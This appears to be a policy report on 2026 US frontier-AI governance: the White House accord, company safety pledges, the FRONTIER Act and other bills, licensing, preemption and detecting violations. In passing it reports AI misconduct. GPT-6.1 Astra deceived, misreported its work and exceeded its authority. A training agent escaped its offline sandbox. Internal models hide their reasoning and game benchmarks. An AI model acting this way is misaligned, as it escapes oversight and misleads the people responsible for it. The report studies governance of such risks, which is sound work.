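The government was reviewing models before it finished the framework. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, it worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google announced on 21 July that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Officials and companies settled the terms case by case, and the vague definitions allow them to keep doing so.

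### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more dangers than the June order. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It calls for four layers of control, during training and after release, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set a date for each layer, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

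| Layer | What the company should have | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of what a model can do and whether it follows its developer's intentions, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and measures to stop it breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; meet minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 |
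| External auditor | An independent outsider who assesses whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the staff and auditors and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would "police themselves", as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each grading its own. His comparison overstates the oversight, because none of the four layers lets one company inspect another. Each company's auditor reports to a committee of that company's own board.

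The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Competitors can therefore agree on audits with less legal risk than on slowing development, though slowing development would do more to relieve the pressure on them. The firm also notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023. Three years later, the White House was again asking for voluntary commitments, and the companies' models were much more powerful.

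On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel head Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. They are also expected to examine how companies report breaches by AI systems and how the government could respond better under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. The report could lead to binding rules, but Clayton seems unlikely to favour a limit on the speed of AI development, since he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

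### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was far more demanding than anything in the accord because it applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argued that it would fall behind in safety research, which depends on access to the newest models.

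The revised policy still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic considers itself the leader and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company's six-week delay in November fits that condition, since Axios ranked it first that month. But the promise no longer applies if Anthropic is behind, which is when it has the most reason to cut corners.

OpenAI had made a similar exception for itself in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous abilities. Under the revision, it could relax those safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any relaxation.

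These reasons are consistent with the game between two companies. They also show that a promise a company makes only to itself is weak. Anthropic could change its policy without anyone's permission, and because it did so openly, the FTC had little ground to charge it with deception.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI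 had made it less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authority.

OpenAI gave up a planned product on the eve of its annual developer conference, which is evidence that a company can keep to its own standard under competition. But OpenAI lost less than it might have, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier and still had a new model to sell. The faults would also have bothered customers, who do not want software that exceeds its instructions and then hides it. The standard would be harder to keep if a model pleased customers but endangered everyone else.

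GPT-6 Astra comes closer to that test. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI slowed the model's release because it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company released it two days later with stronger protections. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute then reported that in simulations the model carried out cyberattacks unprompted significantly more often than two of its predecessors. OpenAI had followed its own procedure,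 which delayed the release by a few weeks but still allowed it.

A developer that shelves a model can still use it internally. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but she reserved the "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation in September until it had added precautions, a pause that Altman and Brockman later called costly. It followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline exploited a weakness in the internet's address system during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The pause is better evidence of restraint than the cancelled release, because it held up work on future models. But OpenAI acted only after a failure, and it alone decided when the precautions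 were good enough to resume.

In both cases OpenAI gave up a product or some time, but not its place in the race. Anthropic could have lost its place by keeping its original promise. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but this difference is what the game would predict. OpenAI itself writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments".

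### Could a developer refuse a review?

Some lawyers and critics consider the June review voluntary in name only. The law firm Ropes & Gray subtitled its analysis, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the secret framework a "de facto licensing regime".

The June shutdown makes their case plausible. A developer that refuses a review has to release its model without knowing whether officials object, and the Commerce Department has already shown that it can take a product off the market with one letter. The order's ban on licensing gives developers little protection because it applies only to the section on reviews. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the department was still able to impose an export licence requirement ten days later. OpenAI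 disliked the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 but complied. Taking part also has benefits, including a say in which partners get a model early.

But such a threat works only on companies with something to lose from displeasing the US government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions says that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that. American companies also have some freedom. The definitions are so vague that a developer can argue that its model is not covered. It can also submit the model, wait 30 days and release it whatever the reviewers think, although it would then risk an export control. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objects that "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to regulate such an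 important technology.

For the leading American developers, the first argument is more convincing. After June, any of them would take a serious commercial risk by refusing to show officials a new model. But fear of retaliation makes a company do what officials want, which may not be what safety requires. In February, for example, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic to try to make it remove limits on Claude. The threat also depends on the administration's interest in carrying it out, and by late September Trump was telling the companies to police themselves.

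The accord is even less enforceable. If a signatory has not hired an auditor by 31 December, the accord gives no one the power to make it do so.

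## What would a binding law require, and who would make it?

States have already written into law some of what the accord's signatories only promised. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, though its members made at least six proposals in 2026. In November, Democrats won control of the next Congress, which meets in January.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on large developers, which also earn more than $500 million a year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death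 or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

Under the state code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a model poses a catastrophic risk only if there is a "foreseeable and material" risk that it will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the federal drafts on frontier safety use the same thresholds.

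New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers of the same size but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator and lets the attorney general seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists all three as closely related statutes.

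A company can comply with California's law by setting itself a low standard, publishing it and meeting it, and the law gives no official the power to hold back a model's release. But the leading American developers all do business in California, so the law binds them all at once, which no company's own promise can do.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write detailed rules and receive the companies' reports. A developer's duties would grow with its size, measured over the previous three years.

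| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register, and report about every three months on risks from internal use |
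| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed outside assessor, who judges whether its safety measures are good enough |

The bill takes California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and requires that the harm come from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways. It could give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. Neither a fall in share prices nor thousands of separate small thefts totaling more than $1 billion would qualify.

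Developers would have to report some events that fall far short of a catastrophe. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's parameters or the loss of control of a model. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' July break-ins, though the bill does not define loss of control. Developers would also have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

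Companies would no longer have full control over their safety frameworks, because the under secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. A company that changed its framework significantly would have 30 days to publish a justification. Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, as long as the rest of its framework met the minimum. The larger change is that companies would have to follow the frameworks they publish.

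The largest developers would also have to show unredacted records to an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the under secretary. The assessor would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it will fix any faults, and the assessor would have another seven to give an opinion on the plan. The FRONTIER Act would penalise a company for refusing access or failing to respond, but it does not clearly say that the company must make the recommended fixes. It leaves the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

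Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the assessor puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 15% the expected loss is $150 billion and it fails. The bill provides no method for choosing between those percentages, and honest experts disagree by at least that much. The test would also allow a very dangerous model if its benefits were large enough, even if the people at risk got few of them.

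### The emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Existing law provides no such power. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order exempts them, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company could not evade the order by distilling the model into a new one.

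The secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip both if the danger left no time. The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show the evidence and justify the order. The secretary would have another 30 days to decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making new findings.

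This is much fairer than the letter Anthropic received in June, but less fair than it looks. No court could review a provisional order until the final one was issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Under this bill, the department could have imposed and lifted the 18-day June restrictions before any judge could review them. The secretary would also choose the hearing officer.

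The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some improvised measures. But officials could still send an export-control letter citing another reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign military, and the company would have to persuade a judge that that reason was a pretext.

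A company that broke the rules on reporting or assessment would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. As many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it, so the sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven pieces had passed the House Science Committee by September but none had reached the floor. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act.

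The sponsors made several changes between the June draft and the July bill. The June draft applied its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required audits of all of them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill replaced that threshold with tiers, so a mid-sized developer would have a yearly audit and only the largest would need a licensed assessor. It also shortened the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, from the 15 days that Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes. The July bill has no end date, whereas the audit and disclosure duties in the June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

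The bill no longer protects whistleblowers. An employee could still report an incident confidentially, because the reporting channel is open to any member of the public, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the employer could then fire that person. This is a serious gap in a law about internal deployment, since employees are often outsiders' only source of information about an unreleased model. California's protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the subjects on which the bill would override state law, but they don't cover staff elsewhere.

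On 19 November Trahan published a summary of another version. It would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, and would let states keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

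On the same day, the House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The FRONTIER Act includes all of these too. Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, which was the clearest difference from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, but Trahan's rewrite has removed even that difference. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording.

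Anthropic has written its own bill and shown it privately to members of Congress. The bill would also require testing, publication and outside evaluation, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The June shutdown gives Anthropic a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, but this requirement would also make its models harder to stop.

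### Disclose, block or license

These bills combine two designs: disclosure with audits, and a power to block. Some members of Congress prefer a third, licensing. The difference is clearest in the case of a company that finishes training a model in March, starts using it internally in April and plans to sell it in June.

Under a disclosure law, the company keeps to its schedule. It assesses the model using its own framework and publishes the results in June, and an auditor later checks whether it did what it promised. Officials and customers learn more, and a company that misleads them can be fined. The pace of the race hardly changes, because the law doesn't delay anyone.

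With a blocking power added, the company still keeps to its schedule unless an official intervenes. The outcome depends on how soon the official learns of a danger and how much proof the law requires. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly reports on internal use could reveal a problem in April or May, while a law that covers only releases might not reveal it until June. Some proposals would make a blocking order easier to carry out. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

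Under licensing, the company has to wait for approval. If it needs approval only for release, it can use the model for its own research in the meantime. If it needs approval before training, it may not have a model in March at all. Because every developer would face the same wait, licensing does the most to relieve the pressure to hurry, but it also causes the most delay.

| Proposal | Design | Position in early December 2026 |
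|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audit and emergency orders | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Disclosure, outside checks and emergency orders | Outline |
| Anthropic's draft | Disclosure, evaluation and orders from a judge | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut down; orders after catastrophic incidents | Introduced |
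| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory government testing before release | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced development; permanent ban on superintelligence | In committees of both chambers |
| National AI Charter Act | Licences for companies and for high-risk systems | Framework for a bill |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is close to licensing, because a company that refused the test could not sell its model.

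The furthest-reaching bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop work on models above 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, until a federal review process exists. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Existing models have done both, so the ban's reach would depend on how many criteria a model had to meet.

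### What a licensing authority needs

Aviation shows that for licensing to work well, regulators need measurable standards and companies need a way to show they meet them. No American airliner may carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design, and much of what the agency requires is measurable. The wings must bear one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. A full cabin of passengers must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can use tests and decades of data on how often parts fail to show that a design meets these requirements.

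Frontier AI has no equivalent. Testers can count how many security flaws a model finds, but nobody has an accepted way to measure the chance that it will evade its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act reflects this gap. Each would-be assessor proposes its own benchmarks, subject to minimum rules, so two companies could face different tests for the same danger.

Certification also takes a large expert staff. The FAA has more than a thousand engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists working on it, and still lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that this arrangement had weakened the agency's oversight, and Congress tightened the rules in 2020. An AI regulator would find it even harder to hire enough experts, because it would be drawing on the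 same small pool of researchers as the companies. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. That is $100 million a year, or about half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The July bill doesn't include this funding, and its fees would cover only the cost of registering companies.

Speed is another difficulty, because AI companies release models every few weeks, while certifying a new airliner takes years and a manufacturer may go a decade between new designs. A regulator could cope by licensing the company instead of each model, much as bank regulators approve and examine a bank without approving each loan. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act follows the banking model. Companies would need a charter, renewed every ten years, and executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk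 systems would still need separate approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), so the proposal would reduce the number of reviews without removing the need for a test.

Opponents of licensing say that a regulator without a measurable test can only guess, and that its guesses will cause delay. Sanders and Casar draw the opposite conclusion from the lack of standards. They would keep advanced development paused until a review process exists, much as a manufacturer that cannot show its aircraft is safe may not put it into passenger service. The aviation comparison supports their view that developers should have to prove safety, but it favors their opponents on timing, because the FAA based its numbers on experience with aircraft that were already flying. Disclosure and incident reports could give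 an AI regulator some of that experience, but only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Sacks's complaint that regulation favours large companies rests partly on the cost of compliance, which can take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. If meeting the conditions of a licence cost $20 million a year, a company earning $50 million would spend 40% of its revenue on it, and Anthropic about 0.03%. The complaint also rests on regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they supervise because it has the expertise, pays for the lobbyists and may later offer the officials jobs.

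Thresholds would spare companies most of the burden until they grew large. Under the FRONTIER Act, a startup that had spent $200 million on AI would only have to give the government a report on each frontier model and notice of any critical incident. If it never trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, it would have no obligations under the act.

The thresholds also have faults. A company is a large developer under the bill only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A company with wealthy investors could therefore spend $5 billion on training and, while it had almost no revenue, not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. In a race to be first, a regulator should watch that kind of company. Anthropic's framework, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, avoids this by covering any company that develops very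 large models and has either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. The FRONTIER Act also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made dangerous models possible with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the thresholds.

Jayapal's proposal is meant to limit the power of large companies directly. A chartered AI company could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and its board would include representatives of workers and the public. But Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. A new competitor would need the votes of politicians whom its established rivals can lobby, and an unpopular company could lose its charter in a political quarrel like Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

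Capture can happen without licensing too. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay the assessors who judge them, and an assessor that depends on one rich client has reason to be lenient. The bill requires assessors to disclose their funding, lets the under secretary revoke an assessor's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequate, and orders a yearly study of the assessors' independence. But it also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms might take the work without that protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless assessor.

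The industry's conduct in 2026 gives capture theories mixed support. Anthropic lobbied for rules it had drafted. But NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). If audits were mainly a way for big companies to keep out small ones, the big companies' trade groups would have less reason to oppose audits.

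### Who may make the rules

Congress can displace state law, but a president acting alone generally cannot. Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the FTC has since proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws by implication. EPIC also rejects that theory.

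The administration has had more success with pressure. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on frontier safety plans and incident reports, calling it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, while the Justice Department and xAI were suing over the original. No court had ruled, so the threat of a ruling may have been enough to prompt the change.

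Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws have become narrower. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, but not those about how people use them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the freeze a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states also opposed it.

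The July bill limited the ban to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. That satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, according to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the sponsors also removed the three-year limit, so the narrower ban would be permanent. It would also protect every company that builds or owns an AI model, including those too small for the federal rules. States could not make these smaller companies disclose their catastrophic risks, even though federal law would not require them to do so.

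Trahan's November summary would turn the ban into a national minimum that states may exceed. If federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, a state could keep a 24-hour deadline but not a 15-day one. Other comparisons would be harder. If a state required more frequent audits but let companies keep more of the results secret, someone, probably a judge, would have to decide whether the state law was more protective than the federal one.

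The technology industry wants a single national rule because it fears dozens of conflicting ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions.

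That estimate may be useful for ordinary businesses that use AI, but it has little bearing on frontier safety laws. Those laws cover a few very rich companies, which can afford to file similar reports in several states. Different state rules need not distort the race either, because a strict rule in California applies to all of these companies. The better argument for a national law is that it could do things the states have not done, such as stopping a model in an emergency. A national law that set only minimum requirements would allow this and leave states free to act when Congress does not.

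### What the next Congress could pass

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote of the full House on a combined package in December. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be a member of that Congress, since Californians elected him to the House in November.

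Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. This is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely. Trump can also veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes), so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

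That makes Republican sponsors unusually important. Maloy has sponsored a national minimum that states may exceed, but Obernolte so far has not. If the two parties cannot agree on that point, the states may act first. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

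## How could a regulator detect and punish violations?

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires developers to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before they use it internally. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue finishes training a model in March. A rival is close behind, so the developer skips the tests, and on 1 April it gives the model to its programmers and researchers without telling anyone outside. The regulator has to learn that the model exists, prove that the developer did not test it, and impose a penalty large enough to deter other developers from doing the same.

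### Signs of a training run

A regulator's first chance to detect a violation comes while the model is still in training. If developers have to report large training runs, as they did under Biden's 2023 executive order, a violator must either report the run or break a second rule by not reporting it. Even an honest report would not show what the developer did with the model afterwards.

A training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations is hard to hide from whoever supplies the chips. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in a large training run. At that rate, 10²⁶ calculations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips running for 90 days. A cloud provider's customer records would show who rented that many chips and for how long. Without reading the customer's files, the provider might also recognise pretraining from the traffic between the chips, which exchange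 data constantly for weeks. Later training is harder to recognise because much of it involves running the model on practice tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

These records have gaps. Google trains models in its own data centres, so a regulator would have no outside supplier to ask. Google's chip purchases and electricity bills would show roughly how much computing it can do, but not what it did. A supplier may also have reasons to keep quiet, as Amazon might about Anthropic, in which it has invested billions. A developer of this size always has tens of thousands of chips running, so one more training run may not stand out.

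The records are most useful when a regulator compares them with the developer's own list of models. If the developer cannot explain how it used 32,000 chips over a winter, an inspector can start by investigating that use. If the developer names the model they were used for, the inspector can ask for its test results.

### Why compute thresholds weaken

Most of the proposed laws use training compute to decide whom they cover, because officials can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. But compute is only a proxy for ability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Suppose a model with dangerous cyber abilities needs 4 × 10²⁶ calculations to train today, and better methods cut that by two-thirds each year. After one year, a model with the same abilities needs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is still above the usual threshold of 10²⁶. After two years it needs about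 4.4 × 10²⁵, so a newcomer could train it without having to report it.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI models' abilities are improving faster than growth in training compute would explain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying the company's internal research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed most of it to the help AI gives Anthropic's researchers.

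As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more companies with unremarkable models, and the regulator spends its time on them. Raising the threshold exempts those companies but also more of the efficient, dangerous models. The rule must add up the compute used in every stage of training, or a developer could stay under the limit by splitting one run into several.

None of this would help the developer in the example, because bills such as the FRONTIER Act continue to cover a company that has already trained a model above the threshold. The weakness matters more for new companies, and for duties that apply to each model separately. A law could instead cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI. It could also cover models based on what they can do, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the testing rule applies to it.

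### Models that nobody releases

A law that required tests only before release would not cover this developer, since it has not released anything. Companies may soon keep many of their best models for internal use. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions said that many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. If the companies chose internal use, such a law would not cover the most capable models in the world.

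The sources are anonymous, but other evidence also indicates that the models exist. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though that figure comes from interviews and informal polls. Unreleased models were also behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Holding a model back keeps it from criminals, but the model can still escape its test environment or speed up the race.

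The law therefore needs a trigger earlier than release, such as the start of training or the first internal use. First internal use is hard to define, because developers try out half-finished versions throughout training. The developer in the example could claim that its programmers were still testing the model in April. A clearer rule would apply once a model gets access to the company's real code or systems.

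A regulator could also review the whole company at regular intervals, regardless of what it has released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried this with companies that volunteered. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

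### Audits, accidents and informants

An auditor can ask for test records and find that there are none. But an audit held each January would leave the developer nine months to use its untested model, and the auditor would miss the model altogether if the developer left it off the list. That is another reason to compare the list with computing records, much as a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with its bank statements.

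Proving that a test was inadequate is harder than proving that nobody ran one, though outsiders can sometimes do it. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a benchmark only because it learned to game it during training. Mills' sources add that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it. A developer could therefore meet a testing rule with a test that proves little.

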